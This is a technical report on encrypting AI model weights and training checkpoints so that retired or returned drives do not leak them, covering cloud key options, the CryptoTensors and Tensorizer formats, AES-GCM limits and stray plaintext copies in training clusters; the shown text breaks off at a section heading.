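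Operators also have a legal reason to be careful. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that for some kinds of data, losing control of an unsanitized drive can count as a data breach. They advise organizations to keep records showing that encryption was on and working, because these can help demonstrate that no breach occurred. Without such records, an operator may find it easier to shred the drive than to prove that its contents were unreadable.

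Mistakes and customers' demands explain most of what the two companies do. Google's new policy suggests that an operator can stop routinely destroying drives if each drive has its own key and the operator can verify that it has deleted that key. An AI developer that encrypts its checkpoints in the application has no such per-drive key unless it also uses encryption inside the drive or on the volume.

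### Keys that the customer holds

By default, Google holds all the keys, and its key encryption keys typically protect data from many customers. A developer that stores checkpoints with Google can take over some of the key management. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes the main options, and Google documents two more separately. The options differ in who controls the key encryption key and in how much Google's storage and key systems handle in readable form.

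| Option | Who controls the key encryption key | What Google's storage and key systems handle in readable form |
|---|---|---|
| Default encryption | Google | The data and all the keys |
| Customer-managed key in software | The customer, through Google's key service | The data, the data keys and the key encryption key, while in use |
| Customer-managed key in an HSM | The customer, through Google's key service | The data and the data keys, while in use |
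| External key manager | The customer, outside Google | The data and the data keys, while in use |
| Customer-supplied key | The customer, who sends it with each request | The data, the data keys and the supplied key, during the request |
| Client-side encryption | The customer | Metadata |

With a customer-managed key, the developer decides which services and staff may use the key, and can disable or destroy it. Google also offers a stronger version on dedicated HSM hardware. *Introducing Single-tenant Cloud HSM to support more data encryption control* (Bapat and Rad, 2026) explains that customers can withdraw Google's authorization at any time, making every key in their section of the HSM unavailable. With a customer-supplied key, Google Cloud removes the key from its storage servers after each operation and keeps only a hash, which lets it recognize the same key next time but not reconstruct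 it.

In all these cases, Google's storage service still encrypts the weights itself, so it receives them as plaintext. Google says none of its employees can see customers' unencrypted keys, but the customer has to trust Google's controls on both the keys and the data.

Client-side encryption avoids this because the developer encrypts the checkpoint before uploading it. Google Cloud's *Client-side encryption keys* confirms that the storage service does not have the developer's keys. The service encrypts the file a second time with its own keys. The developer still has to decide where to keep the key encryption key. If the developer uses Google's key management service, Google has the ciphertext, the wrapped data keys and the key that unwraps them, and only Google's own access controls keep them apart. A developer that wants protection from Google itself needs to keep that key outside Google.

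Even then, Google can see each file's size, upload time and source IP address. A series of 14 TB files would suggest a model with about a trillion parameters, and the upload times would show how often the developer saves a checkpoint. If the developer also trains the model on Google's machines, the training program has to decrypt the weights in those machines' memory, and the developer would need an enclave to keep Google from reading them there.

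Cloud customers do not choose which drives store their checkpoints or how Google disposes of those drives. Customers who hold the encryption key can make old copies unreadable wherever they are by destroying the key, though not immediately. Google's key management service normally waits 30 days before it destroys a key, in case the customer made a mistake. Copies of the key in backups last longer, and Google's general limit for deleting customer data is about 180 days. The customer also has to destroy any copy of the key kept outside Google.

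In Google's Cloud Storage service, a new key encrypts only new files. So a developer that wants to make old checkpoints unreadable has to destroy the old key, and loses every other file encrypted with it. A developer that uses a separate key for each training run can destroy one run's key without losing the checkpoints from other runs.

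## CryptoTensors and Tensorizer: encrypted file formats for model weights

If a developer encrypts a checkpoint as a single block before uploading it, programs have to process the whole file, even though they often need only part of it. CryptoTensors and Tensorizer are published formats that encrypt the weights piece by piece instead. CryptoTensors is a research design from December 2025, with a public software version based on it. Tensorizer comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI processors. With either format, someone who finds the drive holding the file cannot read the encrypted weights without the key. But both formats leave a description of the model readable and make it easy to store the key on the same drive.

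### The Safetensors file underneath

CryptoTensors extends Safetensors, a format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face that many developers use to publish open models. It stores a model's weights as tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A large model has hundreds of them or more. The file has three parts, which aiyah-meloken's *Crate cryptotensors*, the documentation for the public version of CryptoTensors, describes byte by byte:

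1. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header.
2. The header is readable text in the JSON format. For each tensor, it lists the name, the type of number, the shape, and the positions where the data begins and ends.
3. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, one tensor after another.

Hugging Face designed Safetensors to replace files that use Python's pickle format and can therefore contain code that runs when someone opens them. A Safetensors file contains only data.

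The header also lets a program load part of a model. If a server splits a model across eight processors, the program for each processor can look up the tensors it needs and read only those. The operating system can also "map" the file, so it appears to be in memory already, and fetch each part from the drive when a program first uses it.

If a program encrypts a whole weight file as one message, standard tools no longer recognize the file, and a program loading it cannot find a tensor until it has decrypted the header. AES-GCM also produces only one tag for the whole message, so the loading program has to process every byte before it can tell whether anyone has tampered with the data. To use 2 GB of a 2 TB file safely, it would have to read all 2 TB.

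### How CryptoTensors saves and loads a model

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, solve this by leaving the header readable and encrypting each tensor separately. To save a model, the program does the following:

1. It generates a random data encryption key for each tensor, and a random starting value. Cryptographers call the starting value a nonce or initialization vector. It is not secret, but it must be different each time the same key encrypts something.
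2. It encrypts the tensor, in the paper's tests with AES-256-GCM. The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, and the cipher also produces a 16-byte tag.
3. It wraps the data key under a master key, which is the key encryption key in this format.
4. It adds the wrapped keys, starting values and tags to the header, along with a note of where to find the master key and a policy stating who may use the model.
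5. It signs the header, so that a later reader can detect any change to it.
6. It writes the header and the encrypted tensors to the file.

Since the starting values and tags are in the header, each encrypted tensor takes up the same space as before. Ordinary Safetensors software can still open the file, but the weights it loads are meaningless. Encryption adds about 0.25 KB per tensor to the header. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 707 tensors, it added 178 KB to a file of about 65 GB.

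To load the model, the program reads the header and checks the signature. It then checks the part of the policy that applies to the local machine and fetches the master key from the location named in the header. That location can be a local file, a web address or a key broker, which is a service that checks a machine before releasing a key to it. A broker also checks the signature and its own part of the policy. The program uses the master key to unwrap the data keys, then decrypts each tensor when it first needs it.

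Only the broker's part of the policy can stop a thief. The loading software enforces the local part, so someone who already has the master key can bypass it with other software.

### What the encryption cost in tests

Zhu and colleagues tested a prototype on six of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The server had 512 GB of memory and stored the files on a 10 TB hard disk. They ran each test 20 times and averaged the results. They measured saving and loading in PyTorch and NumPy, two common Python libraries, and then loaded the models in Transformers and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models.

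| Test with the 32-billion-parameter model | Safetensors, unencrypted | CryptoTensors, encrypted | Times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving in PyTorch | 77 s | 150 s | 2.0 |
| Saving in NumPy | 76 s | 139 s | 1.8 |
| Loading in PyTorch | 1.6 s | 95 s | 61 |
| Loading in NumPy | 41 s | 95 s | 2.3 |
| Loading in Transformers | 21 s | 108 s | 5.1 |
| Loading in vLLM | 7.6 s | 112 s | 15 |

Encrypted loading took 95 seconds in both PyTorch and NumPy, so the difference between the 61-fold slowdown in PyTorch and the 2.3-fold slowdown in NumPy comes from the unencrypted loads. With an ordinary Safetensors file, PyTorch works directly on the mapped file without copying, while NumPy first copies each tensor into a new array. The memory measurements fit this explanation. Unencrypted loading peaked at about 62,000 MiB in PyTorch, or one copy of the model, and about 123,000 MiB in NumPy, or two copies.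 Encrypted loading peaked at about 186,000 MiB in both, or three copies.

The 1.6 seconds cannot include reading the file from the hard disk, because at 250 MB per second a disk needs more than four minutes to read 65 GB. The operating system had probably kept the file in memory after an earlier run. The 77-second save was also too fast for the disk, so much of the data had probably not yet been written to it when the timer stopped.

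The tests therefore compare encryption with the speed of memory, which makes its overhead look larger than it would be in most real use. Reading the model from a hard disk takes four minutes even without encryption, and well-written software could decrypt one tensor while reading the next.

Most of the extra time needed to save a tensor with encryption went on copying it, which the program did to avoid overwriting the original. Saving one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.399 seconds without encryption and 0.611 seconds with it. Of the additional 0.212 seconds, copying took 0.165 and encrypting the copy took 0.046. Loading the same tensor in PyTorch took 0.410 seconds, including 0.185 for copying the encrypted data, 0.055 for decrypting it and 0.168 for passing the result to Python.

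Better software can avoid much of this copying. According to aiyah-meloken, the public version passes decrypted tensors to Python without another copy, which should remove most of the third source of overhead.

Once a model had loaded, encryption changed the number of tokens generated per second by no more than about 6% in Transformers and 3% in vLLM. Loading was much slower. In vLLM, encrypted models took between 6 and 20 times as long to load as unencrypted ones, depending on their size. Zhu and colleagues give the average slowdown as about 8 times, but the loading times they report give an average of about 13. Slow loading matters more to a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises.

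### Encrypting a 14 TB checkpoint

Encrypting 300 MiB in 0.046 seconds is a rate of about 6.9 GB per second, which is plausible because modern processors have special instructions for AES. LMCache (2026), whose software stores intermediate results from language models, reports about 4–8 GB per second per processor core for AES-128. AES-256 is slower because it needs 14 rounds of scrambling per block instead of 10, so 6.9 GB per second is towards the fast end of what one core could do.

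At that rate, a single stream would take about 34 minutes to encrypt the 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. But in a large training run, each host (server) usually saves its own part of the checkpoint. With 1,000 hosts, each would encrypt 14 GB in about 2 seconds.

The prototype would be slower because it copies data. Encryption added 73 seconds to saving the 65 GB model in PyTorch, or about 0.9 GB per second. At that rate, a 14 TB checkpoint would take an extra 4.4 hours in one stream, or 16 seconds if split across 1,000 hosts.

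| Speed of encryption | One stream | 1,000 hosts | Share of training time with 1,000 hosts, saving every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 GB/s (the cipher alone) | 34 minutes | 2 s | 0.1% |
| 0.9 GB/s (the prototype, with its copying) | 4.4 hours | 16 s | 0.9% |

The last column assumes that training stops while the hosts encrypt. Many training programs copy the weights into ordinary memory and continue training while they write the copy to storage. They could also encrypt the copy during that time.

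The prototype also needs about 50% more peak memory to save a file, because it holds an encrypted copy of the whole model until it finishes writing. A host that saves 14 GB needs another 14 GB of memory, which is not much on an AI server with a terabyte or more. Speed is a weak reason to leave checkpoints unencrypted.

### Two limits of AES-GCM

AES-GCM has two limits that matter for files of this size, and both follow from how it works. The cipher joins the 12-byte starting value to a 4-byte counter and encrypts the result with AES to produce 16 random-looking bytes. It XORs these with the first 16 bytes of data, then raises the counter by one and does the same for the next 16 bytes. The sequence of random-looking bytes is called the keystream.

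A 4-byte counter has about 4.3 billion values, and each one covers 16 bytes, so one message can be at most about 64 GiB. If a message exceeded this limit, the counter would return to its starting value and the keystream would repeat.

The same thing happens if a program uses a key and a starting value together twice. Suppose it encrypts two checkpoints, F₁ and F₂, with the same keystream S:

C₁ = F₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = F₂ ⊕ S, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = F₁ ⊕ F₂.

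Anyone who has both ciphertexts can combine them to cancel out the keystream, without knowing the key. If they also know one of the checkpoints, they can recover the other in full. This could easily happen to a developer that trains a published model further on private data, because the first checkpoint, F₁, is the published model. Repeating a starting value also lets an attacker forge tags.

CryptoTensors largely avoids this because it generates a new key for each tensor every time it saves. The master key still encrypts many data keys, each with its own random starting value, but the NIST standard for AES-GCM allows about 4.3 billion random starting values under one key, enough for about 6 million files with 707 tensors each.

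The AES-GCM limit on message size, 64 GiB, is easier to reach. The paper's design encrypts each tensor as one message. A tensor would need more than 34 billion weights at 2 bytes each to exceed the limit, and few models contain one that large. But some training software joins everything a host has to save into one long array, or combines the same tensor from every layer. If 100 hosts each saved 1% of a 14 TB checkpoint as a single array, each array would be 140 GB, about twice the limit. Encrypting a checkpoint of that size takes at least 204 AES-GCM messages.

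The public version of CryptoTensors solves this by dividing each tensor into chunks. In aiyah-meloken's *cryptotensors 0.2.3*, the default chunk is 2 MiB, so a 300 MiB tensor becomes 150 messages. The program adds the chunk's number to the last four bytes of the tensor's starting value, so each chunk gets a different starting value. If the sum would overflow, the program stops with an error rather than reuse a value. Each chunk has its own tag, so a 14 TB checkpoint would have about 6.7 million tags, which would take up only 107 MB before the program converts them to text for the header.

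Chunks do not help if the random number generator fails. Two copies of a virtual machine started from the same snapshot could, in principle, generate the same "random" numbers and encrypt different weights with the same data keys and starting values. Modern operating systems try to prevent this, but a different cipher mode gives more protection. A cryptography audit of the backup tool Plakar (2025) recommended switching from AES-GCM to AES-GCM-SIV, which calculates the starting value from the data. Different data then almost certainly gets a different keystream, even if the key repeats.

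AES-GCM-SIV has to hold a whole chunk in memory before encrypting it, which is easy with 2 MiB chunks. With the same key, it also encrypts identical data to identical ciphertext, so someone with two checkpoints could see which chunks had not changed. Using a new key for each tensor at each save also prevents this, as long as the generator works.

### A CryptoTensors file on a retired drive

CryptoTensors largely meets the first condition for releasing a drive, which is that sensitive data was never written to it unencrypted. The program encrypts the weights in memory and writes only their ciphertext to disk, but this protection does not extend to the header.

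Anyone who finds the drive can read the name, shape and number type of every tensor. The 300 MiB tensor in the tests has 151,936 rows and 1,024 columns. Together with its name, this would show that the model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, each represented by 1,024 numbers. The other names and shapes usually show how many layers the model has, how wide they are and, in a mixture-of-experts model, how many experts there are. The total number of parameters can be calculated from the shapes. In a full training checkpoint, the names would probably also show which optimizer the developer used.

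These details aren't enough to run the model, but developers of leading models often keep them secret, and a competitor could learn from them. They would also help someone who later obtained the key, because a thief would still need the architecture, according to RAND. The header can also contain the key broker's address and the conditions for releasing the key, which would help someone plan an attack on the broker.

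The feature list in aiyah-meloken's documentation describes the whole header as encrypted. This must be a mistake, since the format description on the same page shows the header as readable text, and ordinary Safetensors software needs it to be readable. A developer who wants to hide the header can put the file on an encrypted volume, so that the drive stores the header only as ciphertext. Replacing the tensor names with meaningless ones would hide some information, but the shapes would still reveal a lot.

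CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some of a model's tensors. In a test on the 8-billion-parameter model, encrypting a random 10% of the tensors increased saving time by only about 5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that users could encrypt only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, and cite research finding that a small share of the weights matters most to a model's behavior.

Encrypting only some tensors makes sense if the others are already public, as when a company adds a few tensors of its own to an open model. It is risky for a secret model, because the unencrypted 90% may still be valuable, and a thief with enough computing power might be able to train replacements for the missing 10% for far less than the original model cost. Encryption adds only seconds to a large save, so there is little to gain from leaving any secret weights unencrypted. The public version encrypts every tensor unless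 the user chooses otherwise.

#### Where the master key ends up

Keeping usable keys off the drive depends on how the developer stores the master key. In the code by aiyah-meloken, CryptoTensors accepts a "file://" address for the master key, and the loading program reads the key from an ordinary file. If that file is on the same drive, the header gives its location to anyone who finds the drive.

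Operators can make the same mistake in less obvious ways. The public version can also take the key from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. Operators often set these variables in a startup script, which may be on the drive. The documentation's simplest example puts the key in the Python program that saves the model, so anyone who follows it with a real key stores that key wherever they store the program.

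Using a key broker or key management service avoids storing the key in a file. In ordinary envelope encryption, such a service never releases the key encryption key. In CryptoTensors, however, the broker sends the master key to the program that loads the model, and the program unwraps the data keys itself. Every server that loads the model therefore holds the master key in memory temporarily.

A crash dump from any of those servers could contain the master key, which opens every file whose data keys it wraps, including files on other drives. The public version erases its plaintext data keys from memory after use, but this does not help if the server crashes before then. An HSM does not fully solve the problem either. Developers can connect one to aiyah-meloken's code, but the code must still receive the master key itself. The HSM could protect another key that wraps the master key, but the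 master key would still enter the server's memory.

A developer can limit the damage by using a different master key for each training run, or even for each checkpoint. The public version includes functions that rewrap a file's data keys under a new master key without re-encrypting the weights. On an SSD, though, the old header may remain in stale pages, so the developer would still have to destroy every copy of the old master key.

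Whether an outsider could get the key elsewhere depends on the broker. In CryptoTensors, Zhu and colleagues assume that the broker is trustworthy and leave its protection and the distribution of keys out of scope.

### How Tensorizer differs

CoreWeave built Tensorizer mainly to load models quickly. It sends a model from network storage to a graphics processor piece by piece, so the server does not need to hold the whole model in main memory. Encryption is optional. According to CoreWeave's *Tensorizer*, it covers only the weights and leaves the names, types, shapes and sizes of the tensors readable. Someone who finds the drive therefore learns about as much as they would from a CryptoTensors header.

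| | CryptoTensors | Tensorizer |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | AES-256-GCM in the tests; others available | A modified form of XSalsa20-Poly1305 |
| What it encrypts as one message | A whole tensor in the paper; 2 MiB chunks by default in the public version | Chunks of up to 2 MiB |
| Keys | A random key for each tensor, wrapped by a master key | A 256-bit key, either random or derived from a passphrase |
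| Readable on the drive | Tensor names, types, shapes and sizes; key source; policy | Tensor names, types, shapes and sizes |
| Protection against changes to the metadata | A signature | None from the encryption |

XSalsa20 uses a 24-byte nonce, twice as long as AES-GCM's, so random nonces are extremely unlikely to repeat even when one key encrypts a very large number of chunks. The chunks are also far too small to approach any limit on message size, according to CoreWeave's *Tensor Encryption*.

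Tensorizer does not detect reordered chunks or chunks removed from the end of a file. This matters when a developer loads a file that an attacker could have changed. It does not matter for a drive that will never be returned, because altering the weights would not help the new owner read them.

CoreWeave states that Tensorizer encrypts faster than other methods because it spreads the work over several processor cores. The speed tests in CoreWeave's *tensorizer 2.12.1* (2026) do not include encryption, so they do not show how its encryption speed compares with that of CryptoTensors. In these tests, the fastest mode read an unencrypted local file at about 4.6 GiB per second.

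Storing the key is again the weak point. CoreWeave's short example generates a random key and saves it as "tensor.key" in the same folder as the encrypted model. A comment in the example tells users to save the key "somewhere", but a developer who copies the code unchanged leaves an unwrapped key beside the ciphertext, and anyone who finds the drive can decrypt the model. The developer could instead send the key to a key management service for wrapping and store only the wrapped version.

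Deriving the key from a passphrase removes the key file, but someone with the drive can then try to guess the passphrase. Tensorizer slows this down by deriving the key with a deliberately demanding calculation from the cryptography library libsodium. At Tensorizer's default "moderate" setting, each guess needs 256 MiB of memory and takes about a second. An attacker who rents 10,000 processor cores, each testing one guess per second, can try a list of a billion common passphrases in about 28 hours. A long random passphrase would survive this, but so would a random key, which a program can fetch from a key management service so nobody has to remember it.

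Tensorizer is easier to adopt than CryptoTensors for developers who already use vLLM. vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* describes it as fully integrated into vLLM, with support for encrypted tensors. According to vLLM's code documentation, the program reads the key from a file on a local drive or in S3-compatible cloud storage.

Keeping the key file in cloud storage takes the key off the drive, but the server then needs credentials to download it. vLLM accepts these credentials as settings or environment variables, so they may be in a script on the retired drive. The operator should revoke them before the drive leaves, even if it believes it deleted the script.

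### Use for training checkpoints

Neither format comes with evidence that anyone has used it to save checkpoints from a large training run. Zhu and colleagues tested CryptoTensors only on finished models. CoreWeave documents how to save training checkpoints with Tensorizer but does not report a run that did so. Both formats should be able to store a checkpoint, because the optimizer's running averages are tensors, like the weights.

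CoreWeave's method works with existing training programs that use PyTorch's standard save function. The developer adds a wrapper around the training code, and while the wrapper is active, Tensorizer replaces that function with its own. The wrapper accepts settings similar to those of Tensorizer's normal save command, so the developer should be able to turn on encryption there.

This is convenient, but some data can still reach the drive unencrypted. Tensorizer encrypts only the tensors and saves everything else, such as the training step and the optimizer's settings, in a separate unencrypted file. CoreWeave also warns that if part of the program stored its own reference to PyTorch's save function before the wrapper became active, that part will keep using the original function. It would then write plaintext checkpoints without interrupting training.

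Saving in the background could cause the same problem. The wrapper affects only the thread that activated it, and many training programs save checkpoints from a separate thread so that training can continue. Those saves would presumably use PyTorch's original function unless the developer also activates the wrapper in that thread.

A developer can catch these failures before the real run by saving a test checkpoint and trying to load its tensors without the key. The test should use the same program and settings as the real run, and write to a drive the developer is prepared to sanitize if the tensors are readable.

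## One checkpoint's path through a training cluster: where unencrypted copies remain

A test save shows whether one program encrypts its checkpoints. But other programs in a training cluster copy, convert and cache the same weights, and any of them can leave an unencrypted copy on a drive.

If 1,000 servers evenly split the work of saving a trillion-parameter model's 14 TB checkpoint, each server saves 14 GB. Each has eight accelerators, the graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips that do most of the calculation. On its way to long-term storage, the data may pass through the server's main memory, a local drive, a neighboring server and a shared file system. The developer then makes more copies to test the model, compress it and run it for users.

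### In memory

The checkpoint begins in the accelerators' memory. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) warns that the next user of a shared accelerator may be able to read what an earlier job left there. But this memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and nothing has been written to a drive yet.

Training programs save checkpoints often because large clusters break down often. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang et al., 2026) cites a 54-day period of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, or about one every three hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected.

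To save a checkpoint in the background, the training program first copies it to the server's main memory, a step called staging. By default, PyTorch then writes at least one file for each training process, according to its *Distributed Checkpoint* reference page (2022, last updated July 2026).

Some systems leave most checkpoints in memory. TierCheck, which Han and colleagues tested on 16 GPUs, keeps frequent small updates in a server's memory and copies them to a neighboring server in case the first fails. It sends complete checkpoints to remote storage much less often.

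Google and Amazon sell similar systems. In Google's, the training program saves checkpoints to a RAM disk, a part of main memory that programs can use like a drive. Other software then copies the files to neighboring servers and backs them up to Google's Cloud Storage, according to Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing*. Google recommends an interval of at least 30 minutes between backups. Amazon SageMaker HyperPod, AWS's service for training clusters, also keeps checkpoints in main memory and copies them to adjacent servers, according to AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing*. The sample program in AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing* saves to memory every 10 training steps and to S3, Amazon's cloud storage service, every 50, so four out of five checkpoints are stored only in memory.

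Memory is the best place for a temporary copy if the aim is to dispose of drives safely. Neither company's guide mentions encrypting copies in memory, but nobody can recover them from a drive unless the operating system has written them to one. The operating system is most likely to do this when memory runs short, and the systems use a lot of memory. For GPU servers that copy to one neighbor, Google Cloud recommends a RAM disk 6.6 times the size of the server's own share of the checkpoint, or about 92 GB here.

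### On local drives

Saving to a drive inside the server is slower than saving to memory but usually faster than saving over the network. In a test by PyTorch and Google on 432 GPUs, saving a checkpoint of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 135 seconds with remote storage and 47 seconds with local storage, which can be an SSD or a RAM disk.

Checkpoints can also pass through local drives. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, writes them to a local SSD before sending them to remote storage. Operators can easily overlook these files because they are temporary, but the data can stay on the drive after the program deletes the files.

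A single server's 14 GB is only 0.1% of the checkpoint and would be of little use to a thief, but local drives can hold more than that. Large runs usually train many copies of the model in parallel on different data and combine the results. An ordinary save stores only one copy of the weights, but in PyTorch and Google's test the software did not remove duplicates, so each server wrote larger files.

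In one run at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, each copy of a model was spread over 128 GPUs, or 16 servers with eight GPUs each. With that layout, 1,000 servers would hold about 62 complete copies of the trillion-parameter model, with 125 GB of weights on each server. If every server saved its weights locally and its drive still held the last checkpoint of the run, someone who bought 100 of the 1,000 drives at random would have about a 98% chance of getting all the weights.

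PyTorch's standard file writer has no documented encryption setting, but developers can add encryption with an experimental feature that applies a "transform" to the data before writing it. The source code lists compression and encryption as possible uses. PyTorch supplies only a compression transform, so developers have to write or obtain the encryption themselves.

Encrypting this way should not slow training much. When PyTorch and IBM tested the compression transform with eight threads per process, checkpoints were about 22% smaller and saves took 8–10% longer. AES usually runs faster than this kind of compression. However, PyTorch's separate metadata file would probably stay readable. It names the transform that the loading program needs to reverse and describes the checkpoint, so a thief could learn the model's structure from it, as with the header of a CryptoTensors file.

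### In shared storage

ByteDance has published one of the most detailed accounts of how a large developer handles its checkpoints. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, describe a system that the company uses on tens of thousands of GPUs. It saves a checkpoint in four steps:

1. It copies the data from the GPUs to main memory.
2. It writes the data as files in a folder that Linux keeps in memory.
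3. It uploads the files to HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many servers, which store new files on SSDs.
4. It later moves older files to hard drives, which are cheaper.

In the 8,960-GPU run with 128 GPUs per copy of the model, each save took 51 seconds but paused training for only 0.59 seconds. The checkpoint did not pass through the training servers' local drives, although users can choose to save there when debugging.

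ByteDance keeps every checkpoint so that staff can trace problems back to their source. Every checkpoint past the age limit has therefore been on two sets of drives, and the SSDs may still contain parts of it after the move. The file's path stays the same when it moves, so an operator has to keep the storage system's own records to know which drives have held it.

Wan and colleagues do not mention encryption in the main text. Standard HDFS can encrypt chosen folders once an administrator sets this up. ByteDance rewrote HDFS for speed, and Wan and colleagues do not say whether its version kept this feature.

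Developers that rent storage usually save checkpoints to an object store, a service that holds each file as a single named object. Amazon and Google both encrypt these files by default, and Amazon has done so for all new files in its S3 service since January 2023. The provider controls the keys unless the customer chooses otherwise.

Old checkpoints quickly accumulate there. Google Cloud warns that its checkpointing software never deletes backups, so customers have to do it. A 90-day run with one backup every 30 minutes would leave 4,320 checkpoints, or about 60 petabytes. The sample cleanup command in Google's guide keeps 24 hourly copies, 7 daily ones, 5 weekly ones and one for each month and year, which would leave about 40 checkpoints. As printed, however, the command only lists the files it would delete, so a developer who copies it unchanged won't delete any.

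| Stop | Does the data reach a drive? | Is it encrypted? | Who holds the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Only through a debugging dump | Usually not | Nobody |
| Main memory or RAM disk, on the server or its neighbor | Only through swap or a crash dump | On some servers, by the processor | The processor |
| Local drive | Yes | By default at the large clouds; elsewhere only if the operator sets it up | The cloud provider or the operator |
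| Shared file system | Yes, often on SSDs and later on hard drives | Only if the operator sets it up | The operator |
| Object store | Yes | By default at Google and Amazon | The provider, unless the customer takes over |

The checkpointing guides probably ignore encryption because cloud providers handle it in the layers below. The missing instructions matter more to a developer that runs PyTorch on its own servers, where the local drives are unencrypted unless the developer sets up encryption.

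### Copies made from the checkpoint

Most uses of a checkpoint are unrelated to crash recovery. Over six months, ByteDance's platform rearranged checkpoints 34,794 times to fit a different number or arrangement of GPUs, according to Wan and colleagues. Of these, 19,844 were to evaluate the model, 13,080 were to move it to another stage of training, and only 1,870, or about 5%, were to resume an interrupted run.

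ByteDance used to run a separate job each time to download the checkpoint, rearrange it and upload the result as a new checkpoint. Its newer system rearranges the data while loading it, so it does not need to store a second copy. ByteDance made this change to save time, but it also leaves fewer copies to protect.

Later copies are smaller and more useful to a thief. The developer exports the finished model without the optimizer's data, which reduces its size from 14 TB to 2 TB. PyTorch can write this copy directly in the Safetensors format, which has no built-in encryption. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, then produces a 0.5 TB copy that is ready to run. If the quantization tool writes an ordinary file, the weights are in plaintext again even though the original checkpoint was encrypted.

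#### Inference servers

Servers that run a model for users need to load it quickly, so they often keep a copy nearby. Google Cloud suggests using local SSDs as a cache in front of Cloud Storage for AI work. Google's software for reading Cloud Storage files can also keep a file cache, according to Techstrong TV's *Overview of Cloud Storage Storage for AI, Lustre, GCSFuse, and Anywhere cache*. The overview also describes a separate Google cache on SSDs near the servers, which handled 99% of one customer's reads.

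An object store that encrypts a file for the customer also decrypts it before sending, so the server caches plaintext. If the developer encrypted the file before uploading it, for example with CryptoTensors, the cache holds only ciphertext.

Caching on inference servers is a strong argument for encrypting exported models in the application. If 500 servers each cache the 4-bit model, there are 500 complete copies besides the one in the object store. A thief who gets a drive from one of these servers has the whole model, while a training server's drive usually holds only part of it.

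Google deletes the cache on a local SSD when the job that uses it ends, but here too the data can stay on the drive.

#### Researchers' copies and backups

Researchers make unplanned copies when they download a checkpoint to study it, convert it to another format, or keep a version that performed unusually well. These files can outlast the project. According to AWS's *Data protection*, deleting a workspace in SageMaker Studio, AWS's environment for researchers, does not delete the shared volume where they keep their notebooks and data. Someone has to remember to delete the volume separately.

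Backup software then copies files as it reads them, so a backup of files from an encrypted volume is readable unless the software encrypts it too. A CryptoTensors file stays encrypted in the backup, which also holds the file's wrapped keys. But the developer can no longer make the model unreadable by wiping one storage system, because the backup has its own drives and often its own schedule for deleting files.

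The simplest safeguard is to make fewer copies, as RAND also advises. A developer can also change its export tool to write only encrypted files. Researchers who decrypt a model for their work can still save it in plaintext, so the operator should occasionally search shared folders for large weight files. Safetensors files are easy to recognize because they begin with a readable header.

### Writes that nobody intended

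A program that encrypts every file it saves must still hold plaintext in memory while it works. The operating system and other tools can write parts of that memory to a drive without the program's involvement.

Linux can move files from tmpfs, a common type of RAM disk, to swap space, so a checkpoint meant to stay in memory may end up on the system drive. PyTorch's normal staging area is safer because by default it uses pinned memory, which the operating system cannot swap out. PyTorch pins this memory to speed up transfers from the GPU, and the protection is a side effect.

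Many clusters have no swap. By default, Kubernetes, the cluster software behind Google's and AWS's checkpointing products, does not start on a server with swap turned on. On other servers, the operator can turn swap off or encrypt it.

A crash dump taken during a save may contain the server's part of the weights and any unwrapped data keys. NVIDIA's debugging tools can also dump GPU memory. This is off by default, but an engineer who turns it on could write more than 100 GB from each recent GPU. Engineers looking for the fault may then copy these dumps to a shared folder or send them to the hardware maker.

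Operators can turn off crash dumps or write them to an encrypted volume. Developers who need the dumps can have Linux leave out the memory that holds weights and keys.

Software that downloads models often keeps a copy to avoid downloading them again. Hugging Face's library, for instance, uses a hidden folder in the user's home directory. Weights can also be part of a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. According to Google Cloud, when its servers use local SSDs for temporary storage, Kubernetes keeps container files and program logs on those drives. A developer who builds the weights into an image therefore puts them there too.

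**Memory-mapped files.** A program that maps an encrypted file into memory reads only ciphertext. If it cannot decrypt the data in memory, it may need a decrypted copy on the drive. Some training tools also use local drives as extra memory. For example, DeepSpeed, a training library originally from Microsoft, can keep weights and optimizer data on a local SSD when they do not fit in main memory. It then writes new plaintext to the drive throughout the run, even if the program encrypts every checkpoint.

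Some systems, such as those using NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage, let a GPU exchange data with an SSD without going through main memory. This is fast partly because the CPU does not touch the data, but encryption software running on the CPU therefore cannot encrypt it, and the drive receives whatever was in the GPU's memory. To keep plaintext off the flash, the developer has to encrypt the data on the GPU, use hardware that encrypts it on the way to the drive, or give up the direct path.

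Encrypting the whole area where these files end up is easier than encrypting each file separately, which would require an operator to know about all of them in advance.

### A key that disappears when the server shuts down

Scratch storage is the local space that a server uses for temporary files, caches and staging. Nobody needs its contents after the server shuts down, so nobody needs to keep the key. The usual protection works as follows:

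1. When the server starts, it generates a random key.
2. It creates an encrypted volume on the local drive with this key and puts an empty file system on it.
3. Programs use the volume normally. The operating system encrypts every block they write and keeps the key only in memory.
4. When the server loses power, the key is gone. At the next start, the server generates a new key and begins with an empty volume.

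For data on the volume, this method meets all three conditions for releasing a drive: the drive has received only ciphertext, it has never held the key, and nobody has another copy that could leak years later. Programs do not have to do anything, so the method also protects files that their developers forgot about.

It also works for a failed drive that no longer responds to an erase command, which makes it especially useful for warranty returns.

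However, a power failure destroys everything on the volume. A server that keeps checkpoints there must fetch them from a neighbor or from shared storage after a restart. The systems from Google and AWS already keep copies elsewhere because a server can fail at any time.

#### How Amazon does it

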